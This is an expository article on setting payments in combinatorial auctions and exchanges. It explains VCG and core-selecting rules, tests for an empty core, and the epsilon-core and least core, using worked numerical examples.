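# Setting payments in combinatorial auctions when the core is empty: the epsilon-core and the nucleolus

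## Combinatorial auctions, coalitions and the core

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on packages of items as well as on single items. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) reports that public bodies and companies have used these auctions for radio spectrum, bus routes, truckload transport and industrial procurement. After bidding, the organiser decides who gets which items and what everyone pays. The payments are usually required to be stable, meaning that no group of participants could do better by leaving and trading among themselves. Economists call the set of outcomes that meet this standard the core.

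In some markets the core is empty, meaning that under every outcome some group could do better on its own. This can happen when there are several sellers, when buyers have limited budgets, or when bidders care who else wins. The organiser then needs a weaker requirement. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what they can earn together, offers two. The epsilon-core tolerates a limited amount of instability, and the nucleolus selects the one division that keeps the worst-treated groups as close as possible to what they could earn alone. Both build on the core, which is easiest to understand in an auction with one seller, where it is never empty.

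### Packages and winners

Package bids matter most when items are complements, meaning that a set of them is worth more than the sum of its parts. Cramton and colleagues give the example of a left shoe and a right shoe. Licences in two adjacent cities can also be complements for a mobile operator whose customers like to roam between them. If the operator could bid only on single licences, bidding to reflect the value of the pair would risk winning just one and paying more than it is worth alone. Items are substitutes when a rise in the price of one never reduces a bidder's demand for another, as would normally be true of two interchangeable licences for the same city.

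A bidder usually submits a list of packages with a price for each, and at most one of them can win. Ten items make 1,023 possible packages, so in practice bidders list only those they care about. The organiser then solves the winner determination problem, which is to find the allocation with the highest total value that gives no item to more than one bidder. Checking every combination of bids works only for small auctions, since *k* bids have 2^*k* subsets, and Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, put the practical limit at about 30 bids. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known fast method. It stays NP-hard even if every bid has a value of 1 and no bidder asks for more than two items. Real auctions are easier than the worst case, and Prasad, Balcan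 and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, describe winner determination as generally routine for modern optimisation software.

### What a coalition can earn alone

A buyer's payoff is the value of the items won minus the payment. A seller's payoff is the money received minus the value of what the seller gives up. These definitions assume that a unit of money is worth the same to everybody and that budgets don't constrain anyone, which Ausubel and Milgrom call very restrictive in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. When all the payoffs are added up, the payments cancel, because sellers receive whatever buyers pay. Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2023) show in *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* that total payoff equals the total value of the packages awarded, whatever the payments are. Payments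 therefore only determine how the total set by the allocation is divided.

The same reasoning applies to any smaller group. Call any group *S* of participants, buyers or sellers, a coalition, and let *N* be the coalition of everyone. The coalition value V(*S*) is the largest total gain that *S* can make by trading alone. With a single seller who places no value on the items,

V(*S*) = the highest total value of any allocation of the items among the buyers in *S*, if the seller belongs to *S*;

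V(*S*) = 0, if the seller does not.

Buyers without a seller have nothing to trade. Now take some proposed division of V(*N*) and write x(*S*) for the total payoff it gives the members of *S*. The excess of *S* is

e(*S*) = V(*S*) − x(*S*),

the amount by which *S* falls short of what it could earn alone. It is negative if the members get more than that. When e(*S*) is positive, *S* is a blocking coalition: its members can leave, trade among themselves and share the extra so that every one of them is better off. The core consists of the divisions that nobody blocks,

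x(*N*) = V(*N*), and x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) for every coalition *S*.

The equation requires the allocation to have the highest total value. The inequalities also apply to single participants, so a core division leaves no one worse off than if they had not taken part.

### Two small bidders and a large one

Abhishek and Hajek (2012), in *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example in which a seller has two items. Two small bidders each want one item and offer 8. A large bidder wants both items or nothing and offers 10. The small bidders win because their combined offer of 16 exceeds 10, so V(*N*) = 16.

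The best-known way to set the payments is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which leaves each bidder *i* a payoff of

V(*N*) − V(*N* without *i*),

that is, whatever the bidder's presence adds to the total. The seller keeps the rest. The attraction is that honest bidding becomes each bidder's best strategy no matter what the others do. Ausubel and Milgrom also prove that, under weak assumptions, no other rule achieves this while always choosing the highest-value allocation and charging losers nothing.

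Without the first small bidder, the highest total value is 10, from selling both items to the large bidder. The first small bidder's payoff is therefore 16 − 10 = 6, and this bidder pays 8 − 6 = 2. By the same calculation, the second small bidder also pays 2. The seller collects 4 in total, although the large bidder bid 10 for both items.

The seller and the large bidder are worth 10 together. Under VCG payments the seller gets 4 and the large bidder gets 0, so their excess is 6. If the large bidder instead buys both items for 7, each of them gains 3.

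| Coalition | Coalition value | Excess if the small bidders pay 2 each | Excess if they pay 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and one small bidder | 8 | −2 | −5 |
| Seller and large bidder | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Seller and both small bidders | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller, one small bidder, large bidder | 10 | 0 | −3 |
| Everyone | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The seller and the two small bidders can create the full value of 16 without the large bidder, so a core division must give them all 16 and the large bidder nothing. The seller and the large bidder must together get at least 10, so the small bidders must pay the seller at least 10 between them. Neither will pay more than 8. Payments of 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or 8 and 8 all meet these conditions.

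VCG payments fall outside this region because the rule counts the same gain twice. Together, the small bidders add 6 to what the seller could achieve with the large bidder alone. The VCG rule assesses each of them assuming the other stays, so it gives each the full 6. Ausubel and Milgrom show that, in general, a bidder's VCG payoff is the highest payoff that bidder gets anywhere in the core. Either small bidder can get 6 in the core by paying 2 while the other pays 8, but they cannot both get 6. Whenever the VCG outcome lies outside the core, the seller earns less from it than from any core outcome.

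Complements cause the problem. Suppose the large bidder valued each item at 5 and the pair still at 10. Without the first small bidder, the others could now achieve a total value of 8 + 5 = 13, so that bidder's VCG payoff drops to 3 and its payment rises to 5. Total revenue is 10, and the outcome is in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom prove more generally that VCG payments are core payments if the goods are substitutes for all bidders.

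### Why designers want core payments

Revenue is the plainest reason, and it can fall much further than it does above. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine two spectrum licences, one bidder offering $2 billion for the pair, and two others each offering $2 billion for a single licence. The VCG rule charges the two winners nothing, although any of the three bidders would have paid $2 billion for both licences. Something similar happened in the auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) completed in 2017 to move spectrum from television stations to mobile networks. Some winners paid nothing for certain packages even though losers had made competitive bids. Prasad and colleagues cite a review that suggests core payments could have avoided this but would have caused difficulties in other stages of the auction.

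For a public seller, low revenue also raises a question of fairness to the losers. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that winners who pay so little have not established a fair claim to the items against the competition. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, ask readers to imagine explaining the result to a sceptical public. They recall that people lost their jobs in New Zealand after spectrum auctions in which the winner paid only the second-highest bid, sometimes a tiny fraction of the highest. Core payments remove the complaint, at least as far as the bids go, because the seller can show losers that the winners paid at least as much as any rival group had offered for the same items.

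A bidder can also lower its VCG payment by bidding under false names. Suppose the two small bidders are actually one firm that values each item at 8 and the pair at 16. Bidding under its own name, it wins both items and pays the VCG price of 10. Under two names, it pays 2 + 2 = 4. Losing bidders can gain in a similar way by colluding. If the small bidders are separate and value an item at only 3 each, the large bidder should win. But if they both bid 10, they win both items and their VCG payments are zero. Under core payments, the same bids would cost them at least 10 together, for items worth 6 to them.

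Day and Milgrom prove that, among auctions that choose the highest-value allocation, only those with core payments make it unprofitable for any bidder to split into false identities. Let *T* be any set of bidders, who may all be false identities of one bidder. As a single bidder under the VCG rule, they would earn V(*N*) − V(*N* without *T*). Splitting is unprofitable if their total payoff x(*T*) never exceeds that amount. Since all payoffs add up to V(*N*), this means that everyone outside *T* must together get at least V(*N* without *T*), which is the core condition for that coalition. Because *T* can be any set of bidders, the requirement covers every coalition that contains the seller. Coalitions without the seller are worth nothing and cannot block.

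One argument for core payments, that they remove a seller's incentive to disqualify bidders, does not hold in general. Under the VCG rule, a seller can gain by disqualifying a bidder. In the example, if one small bidder is removed, the large bidder wins and pays 8, which doubles the revenue. Day and Milgrom argued that choosing the core outcome with the lowest revenue would remove this incentive, because revenue would never fall when bids rise or bidders join. Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions*, showed that this claim is true with two items but fails in general with three or more, for every rule that picks a core outcome the bidders could not jointly improve on. The case for the core therefore rests on revenue, fairness and protection against false bidders, which are strong enough reasons without this argument.

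### Choosing a point in the core

A core-selecting payment rule treats the bids as true values, finds the highest-value allocation, and chooses payments from the core defined by those bids. The simplest such rule makes winners pay what they bid, so the small bidders pay 8 each. But bidders then try to guess the lowest bid that will win, and Day and Raghavan point out that wrong guesses can send the items to the wrong bidders. They propose choosing core payments with the smallest possible total. They prove that, by misreporting, a bidder can gain at most its payment after an honest bid minus its VCG payment, so minimizing the total also minimizes the sum of these limits.

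In the example the smallest total is 10, which the two small bidders could split in any way from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2. Day and Raghavan choose the split that minimises the largest gap between any winner's payment and the VCG payment. *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (Day and Cramton, 2012) instead minimises the sum of squared gaps, a method that European spectrum auctions have used. *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (Bosshard and Seuken, 2021) shows that, with two small bidders against a large one, the squared version splits the shortfall between the VCG total and the smallest total evenly. Here the shortfall is 10 − 4 = 6, so each small bidder pays 2 + 3 = 5. Had they bid 9 and 7, the VCG payments would have been 3 and 1, and the final payments 6 and 4.

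Keeping revenue low can conflict with keeping payments close to VCG payments. Day and Raghavan construct an auction with three winners whose VCG payments are 10 each. Rival bids require the first and second winners to pay at least 28 together, and the first and third at least 26. Payments of 14, 14 and 12 keep every winner within 4 of the VCG payment but total 40. Payments of 16, 12 and 10 total only 38 but put the first winner 6 above the VCG payment. Day and Raghavan prefer the lower total, arguing that winners charged 40 could collude to pay 38 and compensate the first winner privately.

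Cheng and colleagues object that minimizing the total payment can be harsh on individual winners. In their example, three winners bid 2 each for items a, b and c, while one loser bids 2 for a and b together and another bids 2 for b and c together. The core payments with the smallest total are 0, 2 and 0, so the winner of b pays the full amount and gets a payoff of zero. Payments of 1 each are also in the core and give every winner a payoff of 1, but they raise the total from 2 to 3. In their simulated auctions, the minimum-revenue rule gave nearly 30% of winners a payoff of zero. Their alternative raises the lowest payoff as far as the core allows, then the next lowest, and so on.

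Governments have mostly chosen minimum-revenue payments near the VCG payments. Prasad and colleagues list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum through core-selecting auctions, for many billions of dollars in total.

All these rules minimise or maximise something over the core. With one seller, the core is never empty because it contains the payments equal to the winning bids. *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection* (Rostek and Yoder, 2025) discusses newer auctions, such as those for water rights, fishing rights and spectrum, in which participants may both buy and sell, and new blocking coalitions arise because a group can trade without the auctioneer. If the demands of all such groups add up to more than the market can create, no payments satisfy every core inequality, and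 a core-selecting rule has nothing to select.

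## Checking whether the core is empty

An auction with one seller needs no fallback for an empty core if buyers can afford their bids and care only about what they win themselves, and if the organiser has found the highest-value allocation. With several sellers, the organiser has to check whether a core outcome exists before setting payments.

### Why one seller is enough

If bids are taken as true values and each winner pays its bid, every buyer has a payoff of zero and the seller receives V(*N*). Coalitions without the seller are worth zero, so they cannot block. A coalition *S* that includes the seller has a total payoff of V(*N*). Any allocation that *S* could arrange alone is also open to everyone together, because the other buyers can receive nothing, so V(*S*) is at most V(*N*). *S* therefore cannot block either, and the outcome is in the core.

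*Core-competitive Auctions* (Goel, Khani and Paes Leme, 2015) and *Shapley Value Based Pricing for Auctions and Exchanges* (Lindsay, 2017) reach the same conclusion. A purchasing auction with one buyer and many sellers works the same way, with the buyer in the seller's role.

*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) proves the slightly stronger result that moving part of a buyer's payoff to the seller in any core outcome gives another core outcome. Coalitions that contain both of them receive the same total as before, coalitions with the seller but not that buyer receive more, and coalitions without the seller are worth nothing. Moving every buyer's whole payoff to the seller gives the pay-as-bid outcome.

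With several sellers, V(*S*) is still at most V(*N*), but the proof fails because nobody belongs to every coalition that can trade. If the organiser gives all of V(*N*) to one seller, the other sellers can find a buyer and leave. If the sellers share V(*N*), a coalition with only some of them receives only part of it, which may be less than the coalition could earn alone. Budget limits, bidders who care who else wins, and shared decisions about a network can each empty the core for other reasons.

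### Three sellers and three buyers

Suppose sellers 1, 2 and 3 own items A, B and C, which they do not value themselves. The AB buyer bids 12 for A and B, the AC buyer bids 10 for A and C, and the BC buyer bids 8 for B and C. Any two of these packages share an item, so only one trade can go ahead. The best trade is A and B for 12, so V(*N*) = 12.

Let the AB buyer pay 6 to each of sellers 1 and 2. Everyone else gets nothing.

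| Trading group | Coalition value | Total payoff | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers 1 and 2, AB buyer | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Sellers 1 and 3, AC buyer | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Sellers 2 and 3, BC buyer | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Seller 1 can leave with seller 3 and the AC buyer, and the three of them would have an extra 4 to share. Paying seller 1 more would prevent this, but the money has to come from seller 2 or from the AB buyer, who already has a payoff of zero. If seller 1 gets 10, seller 2 gets only 2, and then seller 2, seller 3 and the BC buyer together get 6 less than they could by leaving.

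No other division works either. Sellers 1 and 2 and the AB buyer can create the full 12 without anyone else, so in the core they would have to get all of it, leaving nothing for seller 3 and the two losing buyers. Seller 1 would then need at least 10 to turn down the AC buyer's group, and seller 2 would need at least 8 to turn down the BC buyer's group. Together they would need at least 18, but only 12 is available, so the core is empty.

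By the same reasoning, the core would not be empty if the AB buyer bid 18 instead of 12, because seller 1 could then get 10 and seller 2 could get 8, and nobody would want to leave. The core is empty at any winning bid below 18. Having several sellers therefore makes an empty core possible, depending on the bids.

If the three sellers merged into one, the proof for a single seller would apply again, and the AB buyer could pay the merged firm anything from 10 to 12. *The Division of Surplus in Efficient Combinatorial Exchanges* bases a payment method on this idea. The sellers commit to cooperate and share the profit that a single merged seller would make. This commitment restores the core only because it stops two sellers from making a deal without the third.

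### Balanced weights

The argument above relied on spotting the right coalitions. That is difficult in a larger market, but there is a general test that adds up the claims of overlapping coalitions.

Each coalition *S* gets a weight λ(*S*) of zero or more. The weights are balanced if, for every participant, the weights of the coalitions containing that participant add up to 1. Balanced weights can be pictured as a schedule in which each participant divides one full day of work among coalitions. The members of *S* work together for a share λ(*S*) of the day, and a coalition that works for half a day earns half its value.

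Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967) proved what is now called the Bondareva-Shapley theorem, which *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2022) calls a classical result. The core is non-empty if and only if every set of balanced weights satisfies

sum over all *S* of λ(*S*) × V(*S*) ≤ V(*N*).

In other words, no way of splitting people's time among smaller groups earns more than having everybody work together for the whole day.

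In the three-seller exchange, give each of the three trading groups a weight of one half. Each seller belongs to two of these groups, so their weights add up to 1. Each buyer belongs to only one, so give each buyer alone a weight of one half as well, which adds nothing because a lone buyer is worth zero. The weighted total is

(12 + 10 + 8) / 2 = 15.

This is more than 12, so the core is empty.

Such weights rule out a core. If a core division existed, we could multiply each coalition's requirement x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) by its weight and add up the results. Each participant's payoff would appear on the left with a total weight of 1, so the left side would be x(*N*), which equals V(*N*). The right side would be the weighted total of the coalition values, so that total cannot exceed V(*N*) when there is a core.

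The other half of the theorem says that if the core is empty, some set of balanced weights will reveal it. This follows from a linear program, which is a problem of minimising or maximising a sum subject to linear constraints:

minimise x(*N*), subject to x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) for every coalition *S*.

The program finds the smallest amount of money that would satisfy every coalition. This minimum cannot be below V(*N*), because the coalition of all participants must also be satisfied. According to *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020), the core is empty if the minimum is above V(*N*) and non-empty if the two are equal, in which case the program's solutions are the core divisions.

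For the three-seller exchange the minimum is 15. Payoffs of 7, 5 and 3 for sellers 1, 2 and 3, with nothing for the buyers, give the three trading groups exactly 12, 10 and 8. No smaller total is enough, because the half weights also give a total of 15. This is an example of duality. Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, and when both have solutions their best values are equal. Here the dual problem is to find the balanced weights with the highest weighted total. According to *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022), Bondareva used duality to prove the theorem, while Shapley took a different approach based on the same underlying result in geometry.

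The weights also show that the missing 3 comes from packages being indivisible. If buyers could take half of a package at half its value, seller 1 could sell half of A to the AB buyer and half to the AC buyer, and the other sellers could divide their items in the same way. The market would then produce 15, and payoffs of 7, 5 and 3 would be in the core. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026), which derives the Bondareva-Shapley theorem as a special case of a broader result, likewise notes that the core is never empty when each coalition's value comes from a linear program with divisible quantities, but can be empty when the quantities must be whole numbers.

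Indivisibility can also arise without package bids by buyers. Lindsay describes a market, taken from the economist Lester Telser, in which each traveller wants just one seat. A small airline can carry two passengers at a cost of 85 for the flight, and a large airline can carry three at a cost of 150. Three travellers would pay 55, 60 and 70. The best outcome is for the small airline to carry the two who would pay most, which creates a gain of 60 + 70 − 85 = 45.

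The small airline can earn 30, 40 or 45 with two of the travellers, depending on which two, and the large airline can earn 35 with all three. Each of these four groups gets a weight of one third. Each traveller belongs to three of the groups, as does the small airline, so the weights for each sum to one. The large airline belongs to only one group, so the remaining weight of two thirds goes to the large airline alone, which adds nothing to the total. The weighted total is (30 + 40 + 45 + 35) / 3 = 50, which is more than the 45 that all the players can earn together, so the core is empty. Either airline can break up the agreed flight by using the traveller without a seat as a replacement passenger.

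The weakness of the test is the number of coalitions it involves. Six participants can form 63 coalitions, and 30 can form more than a billion. Finding each coalition's value means solving a winner determination problem. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) argues that this is why the theorem has been less useful than first expected. The paper instead follows the approach of Shapley and Martin Shubik, who started from the linear program that finds the best allocation and used its dual to describe the core.

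### Reading emptiness from prices

Shapley and Shubik studied markets in which everyone trades a single item. *The Package Assignment Model*, by Bikhchandani and Ostroy, extends their approach to packages. We can read the dual of an allocation problem as a set of prices, but the price of a package cannot always be the sum of its item prices.

Failing to find item prices is not evidence that the core is empty, as another of Lindsay's examples shows. An airline sells a flight from London to Paris and a flight back. A tourist bids 90 for the pair, and two co-authors who want to meet in either city make a joint bid of 60 for either flight. The tourist should win. But if each flight has its own price, both prices must be at least 60 to keep the co-authors from buying, and the tourist will not pay 120. If the airline instead sets one price for the pair, any price from 60 to 90 is in the core. Milgrom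 (2007), in *Package Auctions and Exchanges*, reports that competitive equilibrium typically fails to exist when some goods are not substitutes, even though the core is non-empty.

Bikhchandani and Ostroy considered four kinds of prices, ranging from item prices that are the same for everyone to package prices specific to each buyer-seller pair. Grosz and Vanoli (2026), in *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments*, summarise how these relate to the core. Whenever equilibrium prices exist, they lead to core outcomes. With one seller they produce the whole core. With several sellers they can miss part of it, so an organiser who looks only at these prices may overlook stable outcomes.

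Bichler and Waldherr (2017), in *Core and pricing equilibria in combinatorial exchanges*, closed this gap with a new linear program. It has a variable for every complete allocation, meaning every possible list of who sells and who receives what, and a constraint that these variables add up to 1. The solution picks the best allocation and its value is V(*N*). In the dual, each participant has a separate price for each package, and an extra variable, πₐ, corresponds to the constraint that the allocation variables add up to 1. The dual is to

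minimise the sum of all payoffs plus πₐ,

subject to three sets of conditions:

- each buyer's payoff is at least the value of any package minus its price to that buyer;
- each seller's payoff is at least the price of any package minus its value to that seller;
- for every possible allocation, πₐ is at least the buyers' payments minus the sellers' receipts.

One can think of πₐ as the margin of an intermediary who buys from the sellers and sells to the buyers. No allocation would earn the intermediary more than πₐ at the given prices. By duality, the minimum of the whole program is V(*N*), so whatever the intermediary keeps reduces the participants' total payoff by the same amount.

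If there is a solution with πₐ = 0, the participants get all of V(*N*). Any coalition *S* has a best allocation it could arrange alone. By the first two conditions, its members' payoffs add up to at least V(*S*) minus the difference between the buyers' payments and the sellers' receipts in that allocation. By the last condition, this difference is at most zero, so the members get at least V(*S*) and the solution is in the core. Bichler and Waldherr add in *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* (2018) that when the core is non-empty, the solutions with πₐ = 0 are exactly the core.

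To check whether the core is empty, the organiser should fix πₐ at zero and solve the program again. If the minimum is still V(*N*), the core is not empty. In the three-seller exchange, the minimum rises from 12 to 15, so the core is empty. A positive πₐ in one solution does not prove this, because every market has a minimising solution in which buyers pay their full bids, sellers receive only what their items are worth to them, and the intermediary keeps all of V(*N*).

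The number 15 appears again because fixing πₐ at zero is equivalent to removing the constraint that the allocation variables add up to 1. The solution can then include half of each of the three trades, the same combination given by the balanced weights.

Unlike the Bondareva-Shapley test, this version works directly from the bids and does not need a list of coalition values. Bichler and Waldherr wrote in 2018 that it takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. That is true when size means the size of the linear program. But in a later version of the work, *Core Pricing in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers*, Bichler and Waldherr (2022) note that the program grows exponentially with the number of bids. For a large market, the program is more useful for explaining what an empty core means than for detecting one.

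When every participant can have individual prices, an organiser cannot fix an empty core by restricting side payments, for example by banning payments between sellers. Grosz and Vanoli prove that the set of stable payoffs is then the same whoever may pay whom, because prices can replace the side payments. A ban would therefore not give the three-seller exchange a non-empty core.

### When only the VCG payments fail

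The core can be nonempty even when VCG payments fall outside it, as they often do. In the auction with two small bidders and a large one, VCG payments of 2 each were outside the core, but payments of 5 each were inside it.

The mistake is easier to make when participants can both buy and sell. Rostek and Yoder show that core selection can be impossible in such auctions even with a single type of good, meaning that no auction can both make honest bidding optimal and always choose a core outcome, because any auction that did so would have to produce the VCG outcome. Yet the core is never empty in their setting, where goods are perfectly divisible and each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

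In one example, an auctioneer has one unit to sell. Bidders 1 and 2 each value a first unit at 3.5. Bidder 3 can also sell a unit, but loses 2.5 in value by doing so. In the best outcome, bidders 1 and 2 get one unit each, one from the auctioneer and the other from bidder 3, which creates a value of 3.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4.5. Under the VCG rule, bidders 1 and 2 pay 2.75 each and bidder 3 receives 3.25. The auctioneer in effect buys a unit for 3.25, sells it for 2.75, and is left with 2.25 from the whole auction.

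Bidder 1's payoff is 3.5 − 2.75 = 0.75, so bidder 1 and the auctioneer have 3 together. They would have 3.5 if they traded alone, so they block the outcome. A price of 3 for every unit is in the core. The auctioneer gets 3 and each bidder gets 0.5, so the same pair has the 3.5 it could earn alone. The organiser of this auction can therefore get a stable outcome without weakening the definition of stability, but needs to give up the VCG rule's guarantee that bidding honestly is always best.

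Rostek and Yoder find that the VCG outcome is most likely to fall outside the core when bidders differ a lot in what they want or already own. In those cases, much of the gain comes from trades that bidders could have made with each other before the auction, and the auctioneer subsidises those trades.

VCG payoffs can still reveal an empty core in a different way. A buyer's VCG payoff, V(*N*) − V(*N* without *i*), is the most that the buyer can get in the core, and in an exchange the same limit applies to sellers. If the limits for all participants add up to less than V(*N*), there is no way to distribute all of V(*N*) without giving some participant more than their limit, so the core is empty.

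In the three-seller exchange, the best trade without seller 1 is worth 8, so seller 1 can get at most 12 − 8 = 4 in the core. The limits for seller 2 and the AB buyer are 12 − 10 = 2 each, and everyone else's limit is zero. The limits add up to 8, which is less than the 12 to be divided, so the core is empty. This check requires solving seven winner determination problems instead of 63. It also shows that the core is empty for Telser's airlines, where the limits are 10 for the small airline and 5 and 15 for its two passengers. They add up to 30, while V(*N*) is 45.

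The check can miss an empty core, however. If the AB buyer bid 16, the limits would be 8, 6 and 6. Their total of 20 is more than 16, but the core is still empty because the winning bid is below 18.

### When the allocation is not the best one

Payments can also fail because the organiser chose an allocation that creates less than V(*N*). All participants together can then gain by switching to a better allocation and sharing the difference.

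If the organiser of the three-seller exchange accepts the bid of 10 for A and C, the payoffs add up to 10 whatever the payments are. All participants together could have 12, so their excess is 2. The core of this exchange is empty anyway, but accepting the bid of 10 can also rule out a core outcome in a market whose core is not empty. Suppose a single firm owns all three items. If the AB buyer wins and pays 11, the outcome is in the core. If the AC buyer wins, no payment puts the outcome in the core, because the firm and the AB buyer could create 12 together and the whole market has only 10 to share.

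If the chosen allocation is not the best one, a computer searching for core payments would report that none exist, just as it would if the core were empty. Organisers of large auctions may face this problem because they may have to stop the search for the best allocation early. Lindsay suggests using the best allocation found when time runs out, and tested the idea on 1,000 simulated auctions with 24 items and five buyers. Each buyer bid on all 42,504 packages of five items. The software found the best allocation within 24.9 seconds in every auction, but took up to 514.8 seconds to prove that nothing better existed. Stopping after a minute would therefore have given the best allocation every time, though sometimes without proof.

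The organiser can sometimes tell that the allocation chosen for everyone is not the best one, because a smaller coalition is worth more. Adding participants can never lower the true maximum, since the newcomers can always be left out. In the example, sellers 1 and 2 and the AB buyer are together worth 12, while the accepted bid is 10. Relaxing the core at this point would be a mistake, because the organiser would be accepting a loss of 2 that choosing the bid of 12 would eliminate.

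## Relaxing the core: the epsilon-core and the least core

When the core is empty, the organiser can still limit how far any coalition falls short of its coalition value. Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, introduced the epsilon-core, which lowers the claim of every coalition by the same amount ε:

x(*N*) = V(*N*), and x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) − ε for every coalition *S* other than *N*.

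In the epsilon-core, the participants together still divide all of V(*N*), but each smaller coalition may have an excess of up to ε. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary core. In the three-seller exchange, the largest excess was 4 when sellers 1 and 2 were each paid 6, so those payments are in the epsilon-core for ε = 4 but not for ε = 3.

### A cost of leaving, or a shortfall to accept

*Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (Karaca, Delikaraoglou and colleagues, 2019) studies how European electricity operators could share the gains from pooling reserve capacity. It treats ε as the cost of organising a deviation. Suppose seller 1, seller 3 and the AC buyer would have to spend 2 on negotiating and enforcing a private deal. They would have only 8 to share instead of 10, so they have no reason to leave if the auction already gives them 8. *Cost Allocation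 in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) describes ε as a tax on any group that breaks away. Under both interpretations, the epsilon-core is the ordinary core of a market in which leaving costs ε, so its divisions are fully stable in that market.

If leaving costs nothing, ε is only the largest shortfall that any coalition has to accept. A coalition with an excess of 2 can still leave and share the extra 2, and the division's only merit is that other divisions would give some coalition a stronger reason to leave. The right interpretation depends on the market. With ε = 2, no coalition gains by leaving if a private deal costs 3 to arrange, but some coalition may gain if it costs only 1. Organisers seldom know this cost, which is a good reason to choose the smallest ε that works.

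### Finding the smallest epsilon

A large enough ε always makes the epsilon-core non-empty, and a linear program finds the smallest one:

minimise ε, subject to x(*N*) = V(*N*), and x(*S*) ≥ V(*S*) − ε for every coalition *S* other than *N*.

The unknowns are ε and everyone's payoffs. The divisions that solve this program form the least core, which Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977) analyse in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*. Derks, Peters and Sudhölter (2013) describe it as the intersection of all the non-empty epsilon-cores in *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games*. Like the Bondareva-Shapley test, the program needs the value of every coalition.

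*Cooperative Games* gives an example in which three players divide 4. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 are worth 2 together, players 1 and 3 are worth 3, and players 2 and 3 are worth 5. In the ε-core, player 1 must get at least 1 − ε, and players 2 and 3 together must get at least 5 − ε. Adding these conditions gives 4 ≥ 6 − 2ε, so ε is at least 1. At ε = 1, player 1 gets 0, player 2 gets anything from 1 to 2, and player 3 gets the rest, so the least core can contain many divisions.

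Player 1 gets 0 here but could earn 1 alone, so the least core violates individual rationality. This can happen because players 2 and 3 are worth 5 together, while all three are worth only 4. In an auction, that would mean the organiser had missed the best allocation. Karaca and colleagues prove that nobody has a negative payoff in the least core if participants are worth nothing alone and adding a participant never lowers a coalition's value. Both conditions hold in an exchange where V(*S*) measures gains from trade.

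To see why, suppose the core is empty and some participant *i* has a negative payoff in the least core. Adding *i* to a coalition would lower its total payoff without lowering its value, so its excess would rise. A coalition without *i* therefore cannot have the largest excess. (This also holds for the coalition of everyone except *i*, because it already gets more than V(*N*).) Every coalition with the largest excess must then contain *i*. Taking a small, equal amount from everyone else and giving it to *i* would raise the total payoff of each of these coalitions, because some of the money comes from outside it. The largest excess would fall, so ε was not the smallest possible value.

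The same program also works when the core is not empty, and ε can then be negative. Young and colleagues interpret a negative ε as a subsidy for breaking away, which narrows the core to divisions that would survive even with the subsidy. If participants are worth nothing alone, no division can survive a subsidy larger than V(*N*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants, because each participant's payoff must be at least as large as the subsidy. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) derives the same limit for energy communities with a non-empty core.

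In many auctions there is no margin, because a losing bidder gets zero everywhere in the core, which is what that bidder could earn alone. The smallest ε is then zero and the least core is the whole core, so it does not help the organiser choose among core payments, for example in the auction with two small bidders and a large one. Karaca and colleagues do not let ε fall below zero. Their program returns a core division if there is one and a least-core division if there is not, so the organiser can test for emptiness and relax the core in one step.

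### Solving the three-seller exchange

Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ for the sellers' payoffs, and *b*(AB), *b*(AC) and *b*(BC) for the buyers'. The constraints for the three trading groups are

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*(AB) ≥ 12 − ε,

*s*₁ + *s*₃ + *b*(AC) ≥ 10 − ε,

*s*₂ + *s*₃ + *b*(BC) ≥ 8 − ε.

Now add them up. Each seller appears twice on the left and each buyer once. All six payoffs add up to 12, so if *b* is the buyers' total, the left side is 24 − *b*. This gives

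24 − *b* ≥ 30 − 3ε, or ε ≥ 2 + *b*/3.

No payoff in the least core is negative, so *b* is at least zero and therefore ε is at least 2. ε equals 2 only if every buyer gets zero and all three constraints hold with equality. Sellers 1 and 2 then get 10 together, sellers 1 and 3 get 8, and sellers 2 and 3 get 6, so sellers 1, 2 and 3 must get 6, 4 and 2 respectively.

Any remaining coalition that contains no complete trading group is worth nothing. Every other remaining coalition is worth as much as the most valuable trading group inside it and gets at least as much as that group, so its excess is no larger. No excess is therefore above 2, and the least core consists of this single division.

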